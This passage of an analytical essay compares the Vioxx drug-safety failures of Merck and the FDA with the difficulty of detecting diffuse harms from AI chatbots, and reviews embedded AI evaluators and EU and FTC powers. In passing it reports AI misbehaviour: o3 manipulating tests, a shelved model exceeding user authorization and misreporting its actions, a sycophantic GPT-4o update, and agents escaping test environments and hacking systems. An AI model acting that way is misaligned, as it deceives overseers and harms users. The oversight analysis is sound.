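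Outsiders could make this comparison from public statistics, without knowing who used the model, but including people who didn't use it would dilute the effect. If a tenth of the population uses a model that raises their risk by 20 percent, the national rate rises by only 2 percent. Detecting that would take about 80,000 events instead of 945. A large country might have that many events, but a new hospital or a change in how doctors record diagnoses could easily move the rate by the same amount.

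Withdrawing a model changes what all its users experience at the same time. The overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted about a week. If 100 million people used it for that week, they accumulated 1.9 million person-years of exposure, more than four times what the example above requires. With linked health records, researchers could compare that week with the weeks before and after. This would detect only harms that appeared quickly. It could miss slower ones, since *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

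Withdrawing an AI system can also cause harm. Diel and colleagues cite interviews with 58 users of an AI companion called Soulmate, who compared its shutdown to the death of a loved one. If distress rises after a developer retires a model, users may be grieving its loss, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the model had been good or bad for them. To find out, researchers would have to follow users long enough for the grief to pass.

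It would be unethical to give people a chatbot to see whether it makes them psychotic, but developers can randomize safeguards. If OpenAI had withheld its break reminders from a random sample of teenagers who had been chatting as long as those who received them, it would know whether the reminders worked.

### Comparing users with themselves

The case-crossover design, which Moslemzadeh and colleagues used on Vioxx patients, also suits usage logs, because every message has a time attached.

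The main weakness of comparing a person's chatbot use just before a hospital admission with their use at other times is that mental illness changes how people use chatbots. Someone who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. The log would show a sharp rise in use just before the admission, even if the illness had caused the rise. Researchers could count only use from before the first symptoms, but relatives and doctors often cannot date those precisely. Changes made by the developer are safer to study than changes in how much a person chose to talk, because the person's illness does not cause them.

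Negative controls can help reveal such errors. These are comparisons in which the chatbot could not plausibly have had an effect, so any association points to bias. If heavy users have 20 percent more admissions for depression than light users, but also 15 percent more for appendicitis, they may simply be more likely to go to the hospital.

Chatbot use after the harm can also serve as a negative control, because talking to a chatbot in June cannot cause a breakdown in May. If use in June predicts the breakdown as well as use in April does, the association probably reflects the illness or the kind of person who uses chatbots heavily. A study can pass these checks and still be wrong, because loneliness could raise both chatbot use and depression without affecting appendicitis.

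### Few non-users and short-lived models

Non-users to compare with chatbot users are becoming harder to find. More than half of Americans have used a chatbot and one in three teenagers uses one daily, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. Teenagers who never use one may be unusual in other ways, such as having stricter parents or less access to the internet.

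Researchers could compare users of two chatbots instead, as drug researchers compare two painkillers. That would reduce confounding, but as in the VIGOR trial, the comparison would not show what either product does by itself. If two chatbots each raise the risk of depression by 20 percent, the relative risk between them is 1, and neither looks harmful.

Frequent model changes are less of a problem for harms that appear quickly. If a model is in use for only three months, researchers need about 1.7 million linked users to get 430,000 person-years of data. But someone who becomes ill after a year of heavy use may have talked to four different models, and researchers could not easily tell which contributed.

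Researchers could instead study a trait that the models share to different degrees, such as agreeing with false beliefs. They could score each model using scripted prompts, then check whether people who had spent more time with high-scoring models were more likely to become ill. The results would still apply to later models, whereas a finding about one model can become outdated within months. The OpenAI and MIT trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's main model five months after the results came out.

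## How Merck and the FDA responded to the early evidence

Better monitoring shortens only the wait for a first signal. With Vioxx, that wait lasted about ten months, from approval in May 1999 to the VIGOR results in March 2000. Merck then took another four and a half years to withdraw the drug. Merck and the FDA spent some of that time waiting for better evidence and some of it not acting on evidence they already had. Lawsuits and a Senate investigation later made many of Merck's internal documents public, so outsiders can partly distinguish the two.

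The main dates come from the record of a November 2004 hearing, the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), and from company files analyzed by Psaty and Kronmal (2008) in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*:

| Date | Evidence | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Comparison suggesting more heart trouble on Vioxx than on no drug | Merck |
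| March 2000 | Main results of VIGOR | Merck, then the public |
| June 2000 | VIGOR findings submitted for review | FDA |
| April 2001 | Three times as many deaths on Vioxx as on placebo in two Alzheimer's trials | Merck |
| July 2001 | Deaths in the same trials, counted in a way that narrowed the gap | FDA |
| November 2003 | Observational study showing a 35 percent higher risk of acute heart trouble | Merck |
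| August 2004 | Graham's study of Kaiser patients | FDA, then a scientific conference |
| September 2004 | APPROVe | Merck, then the FDA and the public within a week |

### What Merck discussed before approval

Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the senators that Merck scientists already expected in November 1996 that patients on Vioxx would have more heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like painkiller. Gurkipal Singh of Stanford University, who had read the committee's exhibits, described emails from early 1997 in which Merck scientists considered excluding people with weak hearts from trials. If patients in a trial could take aspirin, Vioxx might lose its advantage for the stomach, but without aspirin the Vioxx group might have more heart attacks, which one scientist wrote would "kill the drug".

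Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, replied that the scientists had expected the older painkillers to protect the heart, not Vioxx to harm it. Singh, though a critic of the company, read the 1996 discussion the same way. Merck therefore did not invent the naproxen explanation after VIGOR to defend Vioxx. But its scientists had expected more heart attacks with Vioxx than with the older painkillers, and had discussed trial designs that would hide the difference.

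The 1998 comparison is harder to explain this way. A Merck scientist, Doug Watson, compared heart problems in patients on Vioxx with those in patients from other Merck studies, and found signs of a higher risk than in people taking no drug. To Singh's knowledge, Merck never published the analysis.

The FDA's medical reviewer noticed more clotting events on Vioxx than on placebo in six-week studies, and wrote that settling the question would take a larger database. The agency approved the drug anyway after a six-month priority review. Sandra Kweder, then acting director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the senators that Merck had supplied data on 5,000 patients, a large number for a new drug, and that it was reassuring to see no clear risk among them. But only 752 patients had taken one of the two usual doses for a year or more. At the rate typical of the control groups in Merck's trials,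 about one of those 752 would have had a heart attack in a year.

### Promoting the naproxen explanation

Merck disclosed the main VIGOR result in a press release the same month. Gilmartin testified that the company then looked at the safety data from its two Alzheimer's trials and found no excess of cardiovascular events over placebo. Merck concluded from this and from naproxen's aspirin-like effect on platelets that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. That was a reasonable hypothesis in 2000, although it required naproxen to have an implausibly large protective effect.

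The company then promoted the hypothesis as if it were established. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) examines the twelve months from August 2000, during which Merck launched an aggressive marketing campaign, published VIGOR and applied to sell Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis. Merck paid its sales staff cash bonuses for meeting targets and graded doctors by how often they prescribed its drugs. In 2001 it issued a press release confirming what the headline called a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile".

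In September 2001 the FDA sent Gilmartin an eight-page warning letter. The agency accused Merck of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on drug safety. It told the company that no adequate, well-controlled study supported the naproxen theory and that "the situation is not at all clear". It also ordered Merck to stop the offending promotion and write to health care providers, according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads*.

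Gilmartin told the senators that the company had dropped one speaker and corrected statements by two sales representatives. He testified that the FDA asked for no action on the press release and closed the matter.

Merck also put pressure on critics. Singh asked the company for more data on heart failure and blood pressure in VIGOR. When he did not get them, he added a slide to his lectures of a man hiding under a blanket, to represent the missing data. Singh testified that a Merck vice president then called his superiors at Stanford, and that someone warned him his career could suffer. Stanford complained to Gilmartin, who stopped the threats at once. Singh said that Merck's scientists had shared their data promptly ever since.

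### Fourteen months to change a label

An FDA advisory committee discussed VIGOR in February 2001, but the new label did not appear until April 11, 2002. Kweder said that such a change normally takes several months at most and that this one took "much longer than usual". Kweder and Gilmartin attributed the delay to the extra data Merck was supplying from other trials. Singh blamed the system of negotiation, in which a company that disliked the FDA's wording could stall.

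Neither side's account can be checked against a full record of the talks. But the finished label described the VIGOR results without settling their cause, and the FDA could have written that description in early 2001. The need for more data might have justified a delay in restricting the drug, but it was a weak reason for not telling doctors what the trial had found.

The label also gave Merck some of what it wanted. It displayed the stomach benefits prominently, and the FDA approved Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis the same month. The label listed the heart attacks under "Precautions", although Singh said that the FDA's cardiology reviewer had recommended the stronger "Warnings" section. Kweder replied that the distinction was of little use to doctors and that the agency was about to merge the two sections. Merck also secured a mention of the Alzheimer's trials, which had shown no excess of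 heart attacks, but the label did not mention that more patients on Vioxx had died.

Doctors needed the information because the drug helped some patients and harmed others. Psaty estimated that treating 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR with Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year would prevent 24 stomach and bowel events, about eight of them serious, but lead to six more heart attacks. In one study of ordinary users, the heart attack rate on naproxen was about eight times the rate among naproxen patients in VIGOR. If Vioxx multiplied that higher rate by the same factor as in VIGOR, it would lead to 48 more heart attacks per 1,000 such patients a year. Psaty's own health plan, Group Health Cooperative, chose not to add Vioxx to its list of recommended drugs.

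A better label might still have changed little. Graham testified that the 2002 revision had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose, and that doctors seldom change their habits because of a label. His testimony weakens the complaint that the delay itself caused many deaths. Graham argued that the FDA should have banned the high dose or used a boxed warning, its most prominent kind of warning. He believed that a boxed warning would also have ended advertising to consumers, on which Merck spent $160 million.

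### The trial that nobody ran

Neither Merck nor the FDA started a trial designed mainly to measure the heart risk. Senator John Breaux asked Kweder whether the agency had ever required one. Kweder answered that heart attacks are hard to miss in any trial, and that there were few good ways to design a trial specifically to measure the risk. Kweder also attributed the findings that led to the withdrawal to the FDA's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. But by Gilmartin's account, Merck had started APPROVe in February 2000, a month before it learned the VIGOR results. The plan to combine APPROVe with two other trials came later.

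Gilmartin argued that the answer had come about as quickly as possible, because APPROVe needed more than a year to enroll its patients and three years to treat them. That is true of a trial in people at low risk of heart attacks, but a trial in people at higher risk would have been much faster. By the trial-size formula used earlier, detecting a doubled risk takes about 65 heart attacks. At the background rate among elderly and middle-aged people in Tennessee's Medicaid program, that many would occur in 3,800 patient-years. If Merck had begun enrolling 4,000 such patients in early 2001 and followed each for a year, it could have had a result in 2003.

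The strongest objection to such a trial is that giving a suspect drug to people with weak hearts would have been unethical. But doctors were already prescribing Vioxx to many such people, and no one was counting the results. Merck would have had to compare Vioxx with another painkiller instead of a placebo, as it did in VIGOR. Diclofenac affects platelets less than naproxen does, so using it would have avoided much of the argument over whether the comparison drug protected the heart, although diclofenac might have carried a heart risk too.

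### Three heart attacks missing from VIGOR

In December 2005, during the first federal trial over Vioxx, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an expression of concern in which Curfman and colleagues criticized the VIGOR article for omitting three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. A Merck memo dated July 5, 2000, indicated that at least two of the article's authors knew about the heart attacks more than four months before it was published.

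The authors replied that the heart attacks had happened after a cutoff date they had set in advance, and that the same rule had excluded a stroke in the naproxen group. They said they had given the FDA the full figures and that the extra cases did not change their conclusions. The editors answered that the article never mentioned the cutoff, and that it came earlier than the cutoff for stomach problems, so the authors had counted the drug's benefits for longer than its harms.

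The editors had the stronger argument, because a reader of the article could not have known that the two periods differed. The omission made little difference to the relative risk for all patients together, but it mattered more for patients at low risk. The article had suggested that the extra heart attacks were confined to patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin. All three missing cases were among the other patients, and they raised that group's count from 9 to 12 on Vioxx, compared with 4 on naproxen. The difference was still not statistically significant, but the added cases made the drug look less safe for low-risk patients.

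The journal's conduct was also open to criticism. Its editors released the statement before the authors could respond. A public relations adviser had predicted in an email that the rebuke would divert attention to Merck and away from the journal's part in promoting Vioxx. The editors had also learned soon after publication that the FDA held data missing from the article.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

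Merck's handling of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials is more serious evidence against the company. One trial tested whether Vioxx slowed the disease in 692 patients who probably had it, and the other whether it prevented the disease in 1,457 people with mild memory problems. It did neither. Merck's staff and the FDA counted the deaths differently:

| Analysis | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
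|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal memo, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 2.99 (1.55–5.77) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | About 1.7 |
| Kronmal's analysis of the completed trials | 57 of 1,069 | 29 of 1,074 | 2.13 (1.36–3.33) |

The memo used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every death in the patient's assigned group, even if the patient had stopped taking the tablets. The report to the FDA relied largely on an on-treatment analysis, which leaves out deaths more than a set time after the last dose. Deaths long after treatment may have nothing to do with the drug, and counting them can hide a real effect. But an on-treatment analysis can miss deaths among people who stopped taking a drug because it made them ill. APPROVe's first results had the same weakness.

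The FDA noticed the excess even in the figures it received. On December 5, 2001, it asked Merck whether the committees overseeing the ongoing prevention trial knew about the deaths and had considered whether it was ethical to continue. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial had no safety monitoring board, and Merck had not told the hospital ethics committees, because it did not believe there was a safety issue.

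That answer is difficult to defend by either method of counting deaths. A month earlier, Merck had prepared slides for an internal meeting, combining data from these two trials and a third. The relative risk of death was 2.56 by intention to treat (p = 0.001) and 2.43 on treatment (p = 0.015). Merck did not give the FDA the intention-to-treat data until 2003.

Meanwhile the prevention trial ran for about two more years, during which another 20 patients died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. Although that difference alone could easily be due to chance, Psaty and Kronmal judge that a safety board would have stopped the trial early, given the earlier deaths and signs that more patients on Vioxx were developing Alzheimer's disease. Merck's scientists and their co-authors published the two trials in 2004 and 2005 without any statistical test of the deaths, and described the drug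 as well tolerated.

Richard Kronmal had obtained the files while working for a lawyer suing Merck, and he classified the causes of death himself. He attributed 21 deaths on Vioxx and 6 on placebo to heart disease, a difference that made up a little over half of the total excess of deaths on Vioxx. The April 2001 figures do not depend on his judgment, because Merck's statistician produced them.

### Ghostwriting and a trial run by marketing

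Joseph Ross and colleagues, who had also pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials, used the court documents to study who had written the articles about Vioxx. They described ghostwriting, in which a company or hired writer drafts an article and an academic signs it. Readers who took such an article for an independent opinion would have given it too much weight. Fierce Pharma, citing *JAMA*, reported that ghostwriting appeared to be common across the drug industry.

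Some of the ghostwriting accusations went too far. A writer in The Rheumatologist searched the same documents and confirmed several examples. But for one review article, the only document naming the author was a grant request unrelated to Vioxx that someone else had sent to a different company.

Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, examined a Merck trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen. A seeding trial appears to answer a scientific question but mainly serves to promote a drug, for example by getting participating doctors used to prescribing it. Merck's marketing division designed ADVANTAGE and handled the data, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The company hid that role from patients, doctors and ethics committees, and later tracked how many Vioxx prescriptions the participating doctors wrote. Jonathan Edelman of Merck Research Laboratories responded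 in a company statement that the trial did have scientific aims and that the critics had relied on a limited selection of documents, according to the trade publication MM+M.

ADVANTAGE may also have influenced the FDA. Kweder told the senators that the agency had been somewhat reassured by a trial that fits its description, a three-month comparison of Vioxx and naproxen in about 6,000 arthritis patients with very few recorded cardiovascular events. With half the patients on Vioxx, such a trial would cover about 750 patient-years on the drug. At the background rates in Merck's trials, one or two heart attacks would be expected in that time, and two to four if Vioxx doubled the risk, so the trial would have recorded few events whether or not the drug was dangerous.

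### Merck's defense

Merck has always denied wrongdoing. Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" and said Merck's marketing had been balanced and accurate. Merck's board commissioned an investigation by John Martin, a former federal judge, who concluded in the 2006 Martin Report that senior executives had acted in good faith.

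An investigator hired by the board is not fully independent, but several facts support the conclusion that executives believed in the drug. The idea that older painkillers protect the heart was circulating at Merck years before VIGOR, and Gilmartin's wife was taking Vioxx until the day of the withdrawal. Vioxx also had a real benefit. Stomach bleeding linked to the older painkillers killed an estimated 15,000 Americans a year, and Kweder said Vioxx was the only drug of its type with a clearly proven advantage for the stomach.

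Merck acted quickly on the APPROVe results. The trial's safety board called the company on the evening of September 23, 2004, and sent the data the next morning. Merck contacted the FDA within four days and announced the withdrawal on September 30. Gilmartin thought the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label. Kweder testified that Merck had behaved responsibly throughout, although she had not seen the committee's exhibits before the hearing.

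Good faith does not explain everything in the documents. Gilmartin told the senators that Merck promptly disclosed its study results, favorable or not. But the company had kept its intention-to-treat analysis of the deaths from the FDA for about two years. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, said Merck had also held the observational study since November 2003. Gilmartin said that he did not know that study's results and that it had only recently been submitted for publication.

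Merck's investors sued the company for securities fraud in November 2003, so they had to prove that Merck knew its statements were false, not just that there had been a delay. Merck argued that they had sued too late, because VIGOR, the FDA's letter and the first patients' lawsuits had all been public by 2001. The Supreme Court ruled for the investors in April 2010. The time limit runs from when an investor could discover that a company knew its statement was false, and the public evidence in 2001 suggested that Vioxx was dangerous but didn't show what Merck's executives believed.

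### Graham and the FDA's two roles

Graham began the Kaiser study because VIGOR had worried him and the FDA seemed to be planning only a label change. In August 2004 he prepared a conference poster recommending that doctors stop using the high dose. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion. The head of the Office of New Drugs suggested he change it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against that dose. The same month, the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. One manager called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on September 22, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

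Kweder called the dispute an ordinary disagreement between scientists and said the poster's findings did not seem to differ from those of earlier studies. That may be true, but agreement with earlier studies is an odd reason to ask him to soften the findings.

Graham blamed the agency's structure. The Office of New Drugs approved drugs and decided what to do if they later proved harmful, so acting against a drug could mean admitting a mistake. The Office of Drug Safety could study a problem but had no power to act on it. Graham, Psaty and Singh all wanted an independent safety body. Kweder did not object, but warned against looking at a drug's risks without its benefits. An office responsible only for harms might well remove drugs that help more people than they hurt.

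Graham also criticized the FDA's standard of proof for harm. The agency approves a drug only with strong evidence that it works, which protects patients. But when it demands equally strong evidence of harm before acting, patients remain exposed to a possible danger while the evidence is uncertain. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella until the chance of rain reaches 95 percent. The analogy is statistically wrong, because a result that just misses significance does not mean there is a 90 percent chance that the drug is harmful. That probability also depends on other evidence. His point is still sound, especially for minor measures such as a warning.

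### What delay earned and what it cost

Merck sold $2.5 billion of Vioxx in 2003, or about $200 million a month. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits from people who said the drug had injured them or their relatives. Four years later it agreed to pay another $950 million to resolve federal charges and claims, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*.

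Merck pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and paid a $321.6 million fine. The other $628.4 million of the federal penalty settled civil claims, including allegations that the company had misled doctors and state health programs about the heart risk. The guilty plea did not cover statements about heart attacks.

Together these payments come to $5.8 billion, or about two years and four months of sales at the 2003 rate. If an executive in 2000 had seen a one-in-three chance of eventually paying that much, the expected cost would have been $1.9 billion, or about nine months of sales, with most of it due years later. This calculation uses sales rather than profits, and it leaves out legal fees and the roughly $28 billion that Merck lost in market value when the drug's risks became public. None of the Senate exhibits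 discussed at the hearing shows anyone at Merck reasoning this way. Even so, a company in that position had little financial reason to run a definitive trial quickly.

### The powers Congress added in 2007

At the time of VIGOR, the FDA could start proceedings to withdraw a drug, but for most drugs already on sale it could not order a new study or a label change. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave it both powers and required it to set up the surveillance system that became Sentinel. When the FDA learns of a serious new risk, the company has 30 days to propose a label change or object. Talks can last another 30 days. The agency then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. Unless the FDA extends the talks or the company appeals, the process takes at most about three months.

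The Act also requires companies to register most trials of new drugs and submit the results to a public database. Under this rule, Merck would have had to report the smaller Alzheimer's trial, which had finished by April 2001 with 13 deaths on Vioxx and 3 on placebo. Merck would not have had to publish interim results from the prevention trial, where patients were still taking the drug.

Little direct evidence shows that the new powers have brought warnings to doctors sooner. The FDA's count of 12 labeling changes to which Sentinel contributed does not show how long each change took, or whether the company would have agreed to it under the old law. Psaty told the senators in 2004 that companies reportedly started only about 40 percent of the studies they had promised after approval. The power to require studies was meant to fix that, but it helps only if companies finish the studies and the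 FDA enforces the deadlines.

The Act would probably have shortened the negotiation over Vioxx's label, but it might not have produced a heart trial, because Kweder saw few good ways to design one. Congress also left the Office of New Drugs in place instead of creating the independent safety body that the three scientists had requested. The managers who met on September 22, 2004, saw no safety problem that needed action, so they would have had no reason to use a power to order studies.

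## What AI developers disclose and what regulators can compel

David Graham could study Vioxx without Merck's permission because Kaiser Permanente had its own records of which patients took the drug and which had heart attacks. No outside organization has comparable records of chatbot use. Researchers who want to know how much people used a chatbot, and which version, have to ask the developer, who can usually refuse.

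### How a developer's position differs from Merck's

Merck had to run trials and get FDA approval before selling Vioxx, whereas developers can release most AI products without a regulator's permission. No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants such a law.

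A developer also decides which harms to look for in its logs and what to publish about them. OpenAI released its estimates of users in distress voluntarily and has not updated them since October 2025. Merck also chose how to present its pooled analyses, but it had to send its trial data to the FDA, whose reviewers could question its account.

Merck earned more when patients took Vioxx every day for years. The link between use and income is looser for AI developers. A flat-fee subscriber who talks to a chatbot all night costs the developer more in computing than one who rarely logs in. But daily users are more likely to keep paying, and a developer that sells advertising or charges by volume earns more from heavy use. If a harm grows with hours of use, the people most at risk may also be among the most valuable customers.

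AI developers can act much faster than drug companies. OpenAI finished releasing an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began restoring the previous version three days later. The company later acknowledged that some expert testers had thought the update seemed slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because users in trials liked it.

A developer that can easily go back to an older model can reasonably act on weaker evidence than Merck would have wanted before giving up $200 million a month in sales. But it can also fix a problem without telling anyone. If a developer found that a model was making some users depressed and quietly replaced it, those users would never learn why they had become ill, and competitors with similar models would get no warning.

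### Commercial pressure and safety findings

Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that leaked documents showed Meta was training its chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The documents are good evidence of a commercial motive, but not evidence that Meta overrode a safety finding. The group also cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, though companies can break such promises through neglect as well as for profit.

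Release schedules can also limit the time for safety testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, complained that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favor. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in both ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within the scope of what users had authorized and on another of whether it accurately reported its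 own actions. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The decision is evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail, but OpenAI had a clear result, because it could compare the new model's scores with the old one's before any customer depended on the new one. Merck also acted within days once APPROVe gave a clear result. Its long delays came earlier, when the evidence was ambiguous or nobody was collecting it. Tests like OpenAI's would not detect a slightly higher rate of depression among users. The GPT-4o launch is closer to that situation, since the warning was vague and the popularity figures were precise, and OpenAI trusted the figures.

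### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

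Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

METR published its first large study under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. The report states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence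 METR found most informative.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gurkipal Singh was in a similar position when he depended on Merck for data and criticized the company for withholding it.

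METR has still published disagreements with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The terms have also improved since Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication entirely. Anthropic made no redactions to that review.

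### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on November 16, 2026. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
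| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

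Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, will list the requests that OpenAI refused, and will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

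Apollo Research can likewise explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions limited its work, a right that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

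If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

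These rules would matter in a case like Vioxx. Some of the most damaging evidence against Merck came from internal emails, memos and slides. An assessor who could speak only to approved staff and could not read their messages might never have learned of Merck's internal count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials.

Merck's critics could also get evidence without the company's cooperation, whereas in embedded assessment the developers choose the assessors and negotiate what they may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing anonymous sources familiar with the talks, reports that both companies then sought significant control over publication. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which one source said can overlap with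 the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

### Whether assessors can study harm to users

None of these assessors has announced a study of what happens to users. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR's broader access at Anthropic might allow it to examine consumer conversations, but its published work there concerns catastrophic risk and the speed of AI research. Transluce comes closest because it will examine tests for manipulation. But those tests measure what a model writes, and the transcripts Transluce will read come from training and testing, not from customers.

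OpenAI's earlier outside testing had the same emphasis. For GPT-5, the company arranged external tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, help with laboratory biology and cyberattacks. Those are sensible priorities for preventing a single disaster, but detecting diffuse harms requires a different kind of assessor, such as an epidemiologist with permission to count users by age, hours of use and model version.

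A developer might be able to produce such a table in six weeks, because the logs already exist. But redaction could make the table useless to outsiders. The developer could reasonably claim that the number of teenagers who use its product for three hours a day is commercially sensitive. If the assessor could publish only a conclusion, nobody else could use the figures as the denominator in calculating a rate of harm.

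### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

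A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, so the threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, and a small rise in depression among 100 million users could fit it. The harm would be hard to prove. The Commission can evaluate a model to learn how it responds to a suicidal teenager, but not how many teenagers became suicidal. It can ask for usage figures that the developer already has, but the Act does not expressly let it order a new study of users' health or link their accounts to medical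 records.

The Commission's first cases may concern a different danger. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. When it investigates a possible violation, it can demand documents and testimony. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to answer detailed questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law.

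The FTC used section 6(b) in September 2025 to question seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. It asked how they measured and monitored harm to children and teenagers, and how they made money from users' engagement. These are the right questions for a diffuse harm, but the answers can take years to become public. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, almost four years later. A delay that long would have covered most of the time Vioxx was on the market.

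In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Under FTC policy since 1980, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. This standard suits diffuse harms better than the incident-reporting laws do, because no single case has to be catastrophic. The FTC would still have to show that the product caused the injury.

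| Power | FDA, over prescription drugs | European Commission, over general-purpose AI models | FTC, over consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a product before sale | Yes | No | No |
| Demand existing data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order a new study of harm | Yes | Not expressly | Not directly, though a settlement could include one |
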